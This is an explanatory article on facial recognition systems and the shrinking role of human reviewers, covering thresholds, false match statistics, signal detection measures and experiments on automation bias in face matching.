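# Facial recognition and the shrinking human role in identification decisions

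## How a face match becomes a decision about a person

Facial recognition is the automated comparison of images of faces to find out who someone is or confirm that they are who they claim to be. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies to admit travellers, police forces to identify people in security recordings, and some shops to spot people they have banned. Most organisations that use it for serious purposes also have an officer, guard or clerk whose job is to notice when the software is wrong. How much that person does varies enormously. A forensic specialist may spend hours comparing two photographs, while in a semi-autonomous decision process, software produces the identification and a person only approves it, acts on it or corrects it.

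### From the camera to the action

The process starts when a camera takes a picture or someone uploads one. Software finds the face, crops it and straightens it. A neural network (a program that has learned its task from examples) then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Akbari's *Facial Recognition Technologies 101* describes one way to train such a network, in which developers feed it pairs of photographs labelled 1 if the two show the same person and 0 if not. FaceNet, an early network of this kind, had 140 million adjustable parameters. What it learned was spread across all of them, so a template has no entry for the width of a nose that a person could look up and dispute.

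The software next compares two templates and gives a similarity score, a number for how alike the faces are. A password can match exactly, but two photographs of one person never do, so biometric systems, according to the World Bank's *About This Primer*, have to work with scores and accept some errors. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Developers also use different scales, so 0.9 from one product may correspond to 0.6 from another.

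Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. One method is to decide on a tolerable false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system reports as matches, and then find the threshold that produces it. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) compared passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people with one another. They looked for the thresholds that would give false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and so on down to one in a million. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate but makes the system miss more genuine matches.

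Vendors offer guidance on the threshold, but the organisation that runs the system generally chooses it. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), which came out of a Sydney workshop of researchers, police and officials, treats this choice as a policy decision, partly because one threshold produces different error rates for different ethnic groups, ages and sexes. Akbari counts six parties who may shape a single police result: the laboratory that published the algorithm, the company that built the matching engine, the supplier of the training photographs, the firm that fitted the engine into a usable product, the police department that set it up, and whoever took the picture. The officer who later looks at the result may have had no say in any of these steps.

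Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and the distinction fits face recognition well. The score is a kind of prediction, and a match on a screen is a recommendation. A reviewer then decides whether the faces belong to the same person, and an officer carries out the decision by making the stop. A reviewer is anyone who checks a system's result before or after someone acts on it, but the review can prevent harm only if there is time for it between the match and the action.

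Reviewers nearly always compare strangers' faces, which people do much worse than they expect. White and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Rob Jenkins showed people an array of photographs and asked how many individuals were in it. The average answer was seven, but there were only two, as their co-workers could easily see. Forensic examiners partly overcome this difficulty by comparing faces feature by feature, but Edakoth and colleagues point out that many organisations assign staff to this work without formal training or enough time for a full comparison.

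Reviewers who see the machine's answer first may also accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, noted that few studies had measured how algorithms influence people who match faces, and set out to test how an earlier identity decision affects a person's later one. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule software that was right.

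### Verification, candidate lists and alerts

Verification (1:1) tests a claimed identity by comparing a face with one stored image. Identification (1:N) compares a face with many stored images to find out whose it is. For the reviewer, though, the difference between these is smaller than the difference between two forms of identification, a candidate list and a watchlist alert.

A database search returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the US departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, calls this kind of search "investigation" and explains that it needs no threshold, or minimum similarity score. The system can show the nearest faces however low their scores are, so a search for a man whose photograph the police have never held will usually still rank somebody first.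 The report recommends setting a minimum score, which police should override only in exigent circumstances. This shortens some lists and empties others, but a lookalike can still meet the minimum. Lookalikes also become more common as the database grows, so White and colleagues trust a close resemblance less when it comes from a national database than when it comes from a state one.

A watchlist alert is a live system's signal that a passer-by resembles someone on a list of wanted or unwanted people. The system compares every passing face with the list and alerts the reviewer only when a score reaches a set threshold, so the reviewer sees only people the software has already singled out. Someone reading a candidate list has to decide which of the candidates, if any, is the right person, while someone reviewing an alert decides only whether the passer-by is the person on the list, which the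 software has already suggested. Because each face is compared with many stored images, identification also needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against a false match.

### One face in four processes

Take a woman whom police once arrested and released without charge, so that her photograph remains in a database of custody images.

A shop's security camera records a thief who looks rather like her. A detective uploads a still from the footage and gets back a set of faces, with hers near the top and perhaps a score beside it. Nobody is waiting at a counter, so the detective can spend as long on the check as the caseload permits, and can reject every face. On paper, this is the strongest human role of the four. In their report, DHS, DOJ and the White House office advise police to look at several of the top candidates before concentrating on one, and to treat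 the result as a lead, never as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause (the legal ground for an arrest in the United States). The Justice Department's website now carries that advice only as archived material.

The detective now needs corroboration, meaning evidence linking the woman to the theft that does not come from the facial recognition result. This is easy to get wrong. If a witness picks her out of photographs that police assembled because of the match, the identification partly repeats what the match already showed, that she looks like the thief.

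Later she walks past a police camera on a shopping street. She is not on the watchlist, but she resembles someone who is, and an officer's screen shows her live image next to the stored one. The officer may have only seconds to decide whether to stop her before she disappears into the crowd. Officers can decline to act on an alert. But the best evidence that it is false is her identity document, which they normally see only after stopping her, so the check that clears her is part of the intrusion.

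At an airport, a traveller puts her passport on a reader and looks into a camera. The gate compares her face with the image on the passport chip. If the similarity score exceeds the threshold, the gate opens and she walks through without an officer comparing the two faces. Otherwise, the gate sends her to an officer, who can check her against her passport in person and let her in. How long the officer can spend on this depends on the queue. This check is an effective remedy for travellers the gate wrongly refuses, but it doesn't catch impostors the gate wrongly accepts, because no officer reviews accepted travellers.

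The fourth camera is used for behavioural assessment, which means inferring emotion, attention, intent or honesty from a face or its movements, rather than for identifying her. Akbari treats this as a separate branch of face processing and lists attention detection, driver fatigue and targeted advertising among its uses. A guard or supervisor might see a label such as "agitated", perhaps with a short clip, and have about as long to respond as the officer in the street, though they may be free to ignore it. A document can usually settle a disputed identity, but not a dispute over what somebody was feeling or about to do. Akbari also warns that a system built to read expressions in one country may perform badly when people from another culture use it, and a supervisor could not detect that problem from a single label.

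### In, on and over the loop

People who design automated systems describe these arrangements by where the human stands relative to a "loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person must act before the process takes effect, as when the detective must choose a candidate. A human "on the loop" watches a process that runs by itself and can intervene but doesn't have to. "Over the loop" is a less settled term, but it commonly refers to a manager who sets the rules and thresholds and reviews overall results without seeing individual cases.

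Even careful writers use these terms loosely. Singh (2025), in a slide presentation on ways to build in human oversight, uses "in the loop" for both meaningful teamwork and systems in which people simply approve decisions. A single system can also need more than one label. At the border gate, an officer is in the loop for travellers the gate refuses and, at best, on the loop for those it admits.

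Edakoth and colleagues describe a more exact method, which assigns a separate level of automation to each of the five parts of a standard biometric system: data capture, signal processing, data storage, comparison and decision. In the detective's search, a person chooses the image and makes the decision, while software does the comparison. On the street, capture is also automatic, and people mainly decide who goes on the watchlist and whom to stop. At the gate, software also makes the decision for everyone it accepts.

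The order in which the reviewer and the algorithm work matters as much as how they divide the work. Usually, the algorithm runs first and the reviewer then judges its answer. White and colleagues recommend trying an alternative in practice, in which the reviewer and the algorithm compare the same pair of faces independently and someone then combines the two results. They say that operational systems do not typically work this way.

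Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "in the loop". They use "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", to mean mentioning a human to make a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be. They trace the loop back to remote-controlled machinery, where sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back to the machine. Most decision systems have no such return path. When a reviewer rejects a false match, the software may well stay unchanged and can offer the same wrong face again. The paper also distinguishes being informed from being in control, which the phrase conflates.

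Wilson and colleagues make an argument about language and leave the study of reviewers at work for later research. Their argument doesn't show that human review is useless, and Akbari lists it among the things that can reduce the risks of face recognition. Wilson and colleagues probably go too far in wanting to drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for deployed systems, because which errors people see depends on whether a process waits for a person or only allows one to step in. But they are right that the phrase alone isn't evidence of a check. An airport could truthfully advertise a human in the loop at its gates even if nobody looked at any of the travellers the system accepted.

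### Five ways the human role shrinks

Wilson and colleagues prefer to ask who takes part, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. For face recognition, those questions lead to five ways the human role can shrink. A process may have one of these problems without the others, so fixing one, for example by giving reviewers more time, may not fix the rest.

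1. Fewer results are reviewed. Software settles the routine cases and people get the exceptions, as at the border gate. In a database search, raising the threshold has a similar effect: staff costs fall because fewer faces come up for review, and some genuine matches never appear. At the limit is what White and colleagues call a "lights out" system, with no human decision-maker at all.

2. Review is faster. Sometimes the setting dictates this, because the person on the street keeps walking. Sometimes it is a matter of volume. Automation makes it possible to search on a scale that nobody would attempt by hand, and White and colleagues observe that this typically increases the number of face pairs that people have to resolve.

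3. The reviewer lacks independent information. All they have is two photographs that the software has already found similar, often with its verdict attached. Stricter thresholds can make this worse, since the false matches that survive them tend to be the pairs that look most alike. Independent information might be an identity document, a record of where the person was at the time, or simply the reviewer's own judgement, made before seeing the machine's.

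4. The reviewer lacks authority to overrule. A rule may say so outright, for instance by telling a guard to remove anyone the system flags. It can also happen informally, if a guard has to justify ignoring an alert to a manager but never has to justify acting on one.

5. Review comes only after a complaint. The result takes effect first, and a person looks at it only if whoever it affected objects. That requires them to know that a face match was the reason they were turned away, and to find someone who will listen. If they just go home, nobody examines the error, and in the organisation's records it looks the same as a correct match.

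## What error rates imply for the person who checks

At a false match rate of one in a million, human review is close to unnecessary for a single comparison between two strangers. It matters more in a database search, which compares one face with every face on file and avoids a false match only if all those comparisons are correct.

### Searching a large database

Call the false match rate f and the number of people on file N, and suppose the person in the picture is not among them. One comparison comes out right with probability 1 − f, and all N of them with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

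1 − (1 − f)^N

If a single comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match and the database holds 1,000,000 people, about 63 per cent of searches for people who are not in the database will still return somebody above the threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers send it, calls this share the false positive identification rate. Its 2022 note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula.

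The chance that a search returns a false match is close to the number of people on file multiplied by the false match rate, as long as that product is well below one. In that range, ten times as many people on file means about ten times the risk. At a false match rate of one in a million, a database of 10,000 people gives a 1 per cent chance. To keep that chance at 1 per cent with a million people, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million, which would cause more missed matches.

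The 63 per cent is only a guide, because real comparisons are not fully independent. All one million use the same picture of one person, and some people have more lookalikes than others. Suppose half the population never produces a false match and the other half does so in two of every million comparisons. The average rate is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one false match is zero for the first half and 86 per cent for the second, or 43 per cent overall. In this case, the formula's 63 per cent overstates the average risk and understates the risk for the second half.

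The formula doesn't fit all software. Most search algorithms make N separate comparisons and sort the scores, but NIST says a significant minority work differently, and some of those keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the database grows. Only a test of complete searches can establish their error rates.

The chance of a false match also depends on who is on file. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides on its search tests, gives the example of a made-up database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In this example, two different women are falsely matched once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in 10 million, and a woman and a man never. A search for a woman who is not on file has an 18 per cent chance of a false match, against 0.8 per cent for a man, although women are only a fifth of the database.

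### How many alerts are right

Watchlists are far shorter than police databases, but a live camera runs a new search for every person who walks past. NIST gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats on its list and a false match rate of one in a million. About one honest visitor in 2,000 sets off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alerts. Staff can't tell from these figures alone how far to trust an alert, because that also depends on how many cheats come in.

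In an invented example, a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, produces 10 false alerts and detects 80 per cent of the wanted people who pass. If 20 wanted people are in the crowd, it correctly flags 16 of them, so 16 of 26 alerts, or about 62 per cent, are right. If only two are there, the same software at the same threshold correctly flags 1.6 on average, so about 14 per cent of alerts are right.

In this example, a careful reviewer and a hasty one both approve 90 per cent of true alerts, but the careful reviewer approves 20 per cent of false alerts and the hasty one approves 60 per cent.

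| Wanted people in the crowd | Alerts that are right | Right among those the careful reviewer approves | Right among those the hasty reviewer approves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 62% | 88% | 71% |
| 2 | 14% | 42% | 19% |

Odds show what each check contributes. With 20 wanted people present, the odds that a passer-by is wanted are about 1 to 5,000. The camera flags 80 per cent of wanted people and 0.01 per cent of everyone else, so an alert multiplies those odds by 8,000, which makes them 1.6 to 1. The careful reviewer's approval multiplies them by another 4.5 (90 divided by 20), which makes them 7.2 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. The hasty reviewer's approval multiplies the odds after an alert by only 1.5. With two wanted people present, all of these odds are ten times lower.

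So 42 per cent doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer is bad. The careful reviewer still cuts the number of innocent people facing a stop from ten to two, but also lets one in ten correctly flagged people go. On the quiet day, though, officers acting on those approvals will still be wrong more often than right.

A low error rate per face scanned is poor evidence that an alert is correct. Western Australia Police put the incorrect alerts in its 2026 trial at 0.0009 per cent of faces scanned. But on the figures in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, those eight errors made up 3.8 per cent of the 209 alerts.

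### Why the two checks fail together

The calculation uses a fixed 20 per cent for the reviewer, but that figure depends on which faces the reviewer has to compare, and the software selects those faces.

Say the watchlist in the example has 1,000 names. The camera system then makes 100 million comparisons and shows the reviewer the ten false matches that score high enough to trigger an alert. The reviewer doesn't see the other pairs, most of which almost anyone could reject, since many would show a man and a woman, or a teenager and a pensioner. NIST also estimates that two people from the same demographic group are perhaps 10 to 100 times more likely to be falsely matched than two people from different groups. Sex and apparent origin, the quickest grounds for rejecting a match, will therefore often be no help.

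Bigger databases contain more lookalikes, which makes this problem worse, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that scores tend to rise as lookalikes increase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that requiring a human in the loop is not enough, because the software's errors occur in challenging cases that people may be unable to correct.

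People and software share only some of their errors. People can use a scar, a mole or a tattoo that the algorithm ignores, as Edakoth and colleagues point out, and some pairs that confuse software look plainly different to a person. The errors they do share don't justify low thresholds. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of false matches from the loosest range of thresholds and 21 per cent from the strictest, but false matches in the strictest range are about 100 times rarer. On those figures, roughly 40 times fewer errors would get past both checks. A stricter threshold still protects people, but more of that protection comes from the software and less from the reviewer.

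Independent information helps here. NIST suggests that casino staff might take more photographs or look at a visitor's car and companions. It also lists comparing the two faces again, but of these checks, that is the most likely to repeat the software's mistake.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer may approve a false match because the two faces look the same to them, or because they noticed a difference and said yes anyway. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures these two causes separately.

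In signal detection theory, every pair of photographs gives the reviewer some impression of likeness. Pairs showing one person give a stronger impression on average than pairs showing two people, but the strength varies within each group, forming two bell curves that overlap. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of these curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer is guessing. Response bias is where the reviewer puts the cut-off for saying "same", the human counterpart of the software's threshold. A common measure of it is the criterion, c, which is zero when the reviewer leans neither way, positive when they lean towards "different" and negative when they lean towards "same".

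If H is the share of true matches the reviewer approves and F the share of false ones, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. The careful reviewer (H = 0.9, F = 0.2) has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. The hasty one (H = 0.9, F = 0.6) has a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77, so this reviewer is worse at telling faces apart (lower d′) and more inclined to say yes (lower c).

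Telling the hasty reviewer to be stricter changes c, the threshold for approving a match, but not d′, the ability to tell true matches from false ones. To cut false approvals to 20 per cent just by being stricter, this reviewer would also have to reject 43 per cent of true matches. Better photographs, more time or training might raise d′, while a harder set of faces lowers it. Among Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers, d′ fell from 1.81 in the loosest range to 1.24 in the strictest.

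If the careful reviewer moves to a job where 99 of every 100 matches are right and keeps the old cut-off, about 10 per cent of their decisions will be wrong, nearly all of them rejections of true matches. Somebody who approved everything without looking would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. The cut-off that minimises the reviewer's errors is a c of about −2.2, at which they approve about 87 per cent of the false matches. They can still tell faces apart as well as before, but they approve more matches because almost all of them are right.

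That cut-off is best only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a wrongful arrest is worse than a second look at a passport. But the organisation would have to count a false approval as 99 times as bad as a false rejection for a neutral cut-off to be best. Few reviewers will weigh the mistakes that way when colleagues and travellers complain about every false rejection and hardly anyone notices a false approval.

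This is a prediction from a model, and reviewers at work may not follow it closely. Volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues showed a hint of the effect, leaning towards "different". The researchers think this may be partly because nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw showed different people. At a border gate, where impostors are rare, the mix would push reviewers towards "same". A live camera on a quiet day could push them towards "different", since most alerts are false and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss the real one.

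### What the NIST tests found

The leading algorithms are very good at finding someone who is in the database. One test in NIST's update of 18 March 2025 compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million police mugshots. The identity company Keyless came eleventh and still put the right person first in 99.93 per cent of searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The test set no minimum match score and counted only searches for people who were on file.

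Accuracy has probably improved since. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of biometric systems, said it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including one against 12 million identities. It also claimed over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry on a test that matches visa and border photographs. The company is describing its own results, and a 40 per cent cut is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors the 2025 entry made.

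Results measured with a threshold are more relevant to alerts. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, at a false positive identification rate of one in 1,000. That is impressive, but a live camera with the same false positive rate would produce 100 false alerts for every 100,000 innocent passers-by, ten times as many as in the invented example.

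Averages also hide large differences between groups. For its demographic tests, NIST searched a database of border photographs using good-quality, visa-style pictures, with region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. In another example, a search for an East Asian woman wrongly returned another East Asian woman about once in 16 searches, compared with about once in 1,300 for East European men.

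Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women and so offered more chances for a false match. NIST roughly corrects for this by dividing by the number of people on file in each group, which still leaves a gap of about 60-fold. These multiples are for individual algorithms and don't apply to face recognition in general. NIST's advice is to "know your algorithm" and to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives.

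The same score can therefore be much weaker evidence about one person than about another. An operator normally uses one threshold for everybody, and the reviewer's screen may not show that this product produces false alerts more often for East Asian women.

Image quality affects the two kinds of error differently. False negatives, where the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, depend heavily on photo quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites dark skin photographed in poor light and a camera set at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False positives come mainly from real similarity between faces and occur even with pristine images. Poor photographs may make them more or less common, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says researchers do not yet fully understand this effect.

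### Crime-scene stills

*Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to policing. Its examples include the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, which police blamed on a poor-quality surveillance image. NIST concedes that it doesn't have images showing every kind of degradation, but replies that false positive rates can be high even with good images, since its own tests found large demographic gaps with them.

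That reply is correct that good photographs do not remove the problem of false matches, but it gives a detective no error rate for a face filmed from above, half turned away, in the light of a shop doorway. A webcam picture is worse than a passport photograph, but its subject is usually facing the camera. Tests on such images can't establish how often the right person will appear among the candidates for a blurred still, or how closely the wrong candidates will resemble the person in it. They also don't measure the reviewer's performance. Edakoth and colleagues used only evenly lit, front-facing portraits, and left it to later research to test whether their results hold for pictures of operational quality.

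The offender may also not be on file. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with no minimum similarity score, and the offender is in the database in 600 of them. Even if the software ranks the offender first in all 600, the other 400 searches will put an innocent person at the top. The 99.93 per cent score does not apply to those 400. A low similarity score might help the detective recognise that the offender is missing, but a blurred still can also lower the score of a true match.

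## Experiments on people who check a machine's match

In experiments, people who check the software's answers accept many wrong ones and overrule many right ones. Researchers have found that people who compare faces for a living are often no better at it than students. These problems need separate remedies, because staff who learn to defer less to the software may overrule more correct answers, and hiring experienced officers may not reduce either kind of error.

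In most of these experiments, a volunteer looks at two photographs of unfamiliar faces and a verdict that supposedly comes from facial recognition software, then decides whether the photographs show the same person. The researchers control how often the verdict is wrong.

### Following a wrong answer

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people could disregard the verdict altogether. They showed 30 students at the University of Kent 210 pairs of photographs, each made up of a plain portrait and a picture from a student card. A coloured label on each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60 per cent of pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and unresolved for the rest. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore every label.

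The labels affected the students' accuracy. When both photographs showed the same person, the students were right 81 per cent of the time with a correct label, 76 per cent with an unresolved one and 72 per cent with a wrong one. When the photographs showed different people, the figures were 69, 63 and 61 per cent. The difference between correct and wrong labels was statistically reliable, but neither differed reliably from unresolved labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from correct labels helping and how much from wrong labels misleading.

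Only 15 of the 210 pairs showed different people, which is closer to conditions at a border than the even split most researchers use. As a result, each student saw just three false matches labelled "same", so the 61 per cent is based on 90 answers. Accuracy again fell on wrongly labelled pairs in two further experiments, one of which asked people to check the labels instead of ignoring them.

Howard and colleagues ran a much larger test. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a check with celebrity faces. Everyone judged the same 12 difficult pairs, half of which showed the same person twice. A control group saw no labels, while the researchers told the others that a computer, or another person, had already judged each pair. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same" and half saw it labelled "different", so the labels were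 right half the time.

Volunteers approved 25 per cent of false matches when the label read "same", 17 per cent when it read "different" and 19 per cent when there was no label. For true matches, the figures were 72, 66 and 70 per cent. Volunteers recorded their certainty on a seven-point scale, and the average answer moved by 0.39 of a step. The full step described in the paper's summary applies only around the middle of the scale, where a small shift can change the decision. There, a label could move someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

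General distrust of a source did not protect volunteers from its influence. Beforehand, 18 per cent said they did not trust other people to identify a person, while 8 per cent said they did not trust computers to do so. Their answers shifted by almost the same amount whether a label came from a person or a computer.

The label seems mainly to change how much likeness people demand before they say two faces match. Howard and colleagues found that this cut-off, c, clearly differed between pairs labelled "different" (0.27) and pairs labelled "same" (0.05). Distraction could also explain the results if people paid less attention to the faces while reading a label, but they should then become worse at telling faces apart, which would lower their sensitivity, d′. The measured d′ was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.24 with "same" labels, with overlapping margins of error.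 A small loss of sensitivity is still possible, but a screen that kept reviewers' eyes on the faces would probably not solve the problem.

Even with a "same" label in front of them, the Maryland volunteers declined to approve three-quarters of the false matches, but their approval was weaker evidence of a true match. Without labels, volunteers approved true matches 3.7 times as often as false ones, so an approval multiplied the odds of a true match by 3.7. With a "same" label, it multiplied them by only 2.9. A watchlist alert amounts to a "same" label, so someone reviewing alerts always works under the second condition.

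Carragher and Hancock (2022) point out in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* that the researchers in both experiments spread the wrong labels evenly across the pairs, whereas real software makes its mistakes on the pairs it scores as most alike. Reviewers at work may therefore catch a smaller share of false matches than these volunteers did. The imaginary systems were also right only 50 or 60 per cent of the time, and people rely less on a poor aid than on a good one.

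### Overruling a right answer

Carragher and Hancock based their system on a working neural network, which they ran on a standard test of 168 pairs of faces, half showing different people. The network got every pair right, so they had to make up errors for it. In most versions of the experiment, they assigned these errors to the pairs whose scores were closest to the network's threshold.

British volunteers recruited online judged half the pairs alone, then the other half with the computer's answer printed below the question. Between 38 and 53 people completed each version with the computer's help. Control groups, who had no help in either half, did not improve. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

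| Version of the experiment | System alone | People alone | People with its help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75% | 83% |
| Verdict with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76% | 87% |
| Good system, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 77% | 84% |
| Good system, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74% | 81% |
| Mistakes on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75% | 83% |
| Mistakes on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 77% | 83% |
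| Poor system, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 74% | 74% |
| Poor system, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76% | 75% |

All the accurate systems helped people, but in every case the average volunteer would have done even better by copying the system's answers. In the first version, the system was wrong about two of the 84 pairs, while people using it were wrong about 14. Even if they accepted both of its mistakes, they must have overruled it on about 12 pairs that it had judged correctly. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that it would be right 97.6 per cent of the time.

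The same volunteers also followed the system when it was wrong. Compared with people judging the same pairs alone, their accuracy fell by 5 percentage points on pairs showing the same person that the system called "different", and by 15 points on pairs showing different people that it called "same". These figures are rough estimates because they come from only four pairs.

A later version gives a better test because the researchers had the system make its mistakes on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people judged correctly on their own. They expected volunteers to catch these errors, accept the system's other answers and so outperform it. Instead, the volunteers' accuracy fell on the easy pairs too, though by less than on hard ones, and they were much less accurate than the system overall.

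Showing the similarity score made no reliable difference, although people could have spotted the system's two mistakes by doubting only borderline scores. The researchers had told them the threshold was 0.50 and had given the mistakes scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any other pair. A vendor who adds a score to the screen can't assume that reviewers will use it to find the software's errors.

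The poor system was wrong nearly half the time, yet it did not lower the volunteers' accuracy, even when the researchers said only that it would be right on "most" pairs. The volunteers presumably noticed that its answers often contradicted what they could see. People reviewing a system that makes one mistake in thousands get far fewer such clues.

Trust helps to explain why volunteers overruled the software. People tend to rely on an automated aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and Carragher and Hancock note that most people have only moderate insight into how good they are with faces. Volunteers who trust the software usually gain more from it because they overrule fewer of its correct answers, but they also tend to accept more of its mistakes. Telling staff to trust the system more, or less, is therefore likely to reduce one kind of error and increase the other. In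 the first version, people who had matched faces well alone gained about as much from the help as people who had done badly.

The percentages in the table measure overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, so they can't show whether a reviewer who overrules a dozen correct answers to catch one false match is worth having. To decide that, an organisation would need to know how many false matches its reviewers catch.

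People have some room to catch the network's mistakes. Carragher and Hancock used the unaided answers of 383 volunteers to compare which pairs were hard for people and which were hard for the network. The overlap was substantial for true matches (a correlation of 0.56) but weak for pairs showing different people (−0.27, meaning that people did worse when the network's score was higher). With this network and these fairly good photographs, many of the strangers the network rated most alike did not look especially alike to people. The volunteers struggled partly because they did not know when to trust their own judgement.

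### Harder faces and worse machines

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied the difficulty of the faces and the accuracy of the machine. They recruited 320 people in five European countries and gave each 30 pairs of faces, 24 of the same person and six of different people. Participants answered first, then saw the machine's suggestion and similarity score, and could change their answer. Anyone who got more than 80 per cent right earned a 30 per cent bonus.

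When the machine was right 95 per cent of the time, its suggestions raised average accuracy from 71 to 80 per cent on ordinary pairs and from 58 to 65 per cent on hard ones. The researchers also tried a machine that was right only 5 per cent of the time. On ordinary pairs, people largely resisted its suggestions, and their accuracy fell from 64 to 61 per cent. On hard pairs, their accuracy fell from 54 to 38 per cent, even though they had given their own answer before seeing the machine's.

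People working on hard pairs also seem to have had little idea how accurate the machine was. In a survey afterwards, they rated accurate and inaccurate machines as about equally useful, whereas people with ordinary pairs rated the more accurate machines as more useful. This is a problem for human review, because an organisation most needs someone to notice the software's mistakes when the faces are difficult.

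Another machine began by being right 95 per cent of the time, then dropped to 50 per cent and finally to 5 per cent. Among people given ordinary pairs, accuracy fell by four points if they weren't told that the machine had changed and by one point if they were notified each time. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that early success can cause automation bias and that a simple notice can prevent it. They may be right, and sending a notice when a vendor updates its software would cost little, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only 20 people, whose scores varied widely, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 16-point fall on hard pairs.

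A reviewer may see alerts that are wrong almost as often as a machine with a 95 per cent error rate, even though nobody would buy such a machine. In the earlier example of a camera on a quiet day, only 14 per cent of alerts were right. The comparison is imperfect because most pairs in the experiment showed the same person twice, so the bad machine mainly encouraged people to reject true matches, whereas a false alert encourages them to accept a false one.

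### Choosing from a candidate list

A candidate list is harder to review than a single pair, because the software has filled it with lookalikes and the right person may not be on it. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues studied software that checks passport applications for fraud. It searched a database of millions of images and returned the eight faces most like the applicant's. Participants had to find the applicant or say that none of the eight matched.

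People made errors on more than half the lists of adult faces. According to Carragher and Hancock's summary of the results, they found the right face in 45 per cent of the lists that contained it. When the right face was missing, they correctly rejected 45 per cent of the lists and chose a stranger from the other 55 per cent.

In the earlier example of 1,000 police searches, the offender is on file in 600. If detectives performed like these participants, they would pick the offender 270 times and an innocent person at least 220 times. Detectives could do better because they can investigate further, or worse because they often start with a poorer image.

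Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) found that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list of candidates grew longer. This complicates the official American advice to look at several of the top candidates before concentrating on one. A detective who looks further down the list may find an offender whom the software ranked fourth, but also sees more innocent people who could be mistaken for the offender.

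Besides faces, the screen often shows other details, which may include each candidate's score and criminal record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested whether such details affect the choice. They asked 149 American adults to act as examiners in two robbery cases. In each, participants compared a suspect's face from real surveillance footage with three candidates, rated each one's similarity from 1 to 7, and then picked the robber or chose "none of them". The researchers had found all the candidates through image searches, and all were presumably innocent, so picking any of them was a mistake.

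In the first case, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar (4.2 on average) and the face with the lowest as least similar (3.2). But the scores did not affect whom they picked. Of the 110 who chose somebody, almost exactly a third chose each candidate.

In the second case, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates different backgrounds: one had a record of similar crimes, one was already in prison when the robbery took place, and one was a former member of the US Coast Guard. This time, the details hardly affected the similarity ratings but strongly affected whom people chose. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 43 chose the man with the record, 22 the man who had been in prison, and 19 the former Coast Guard member.

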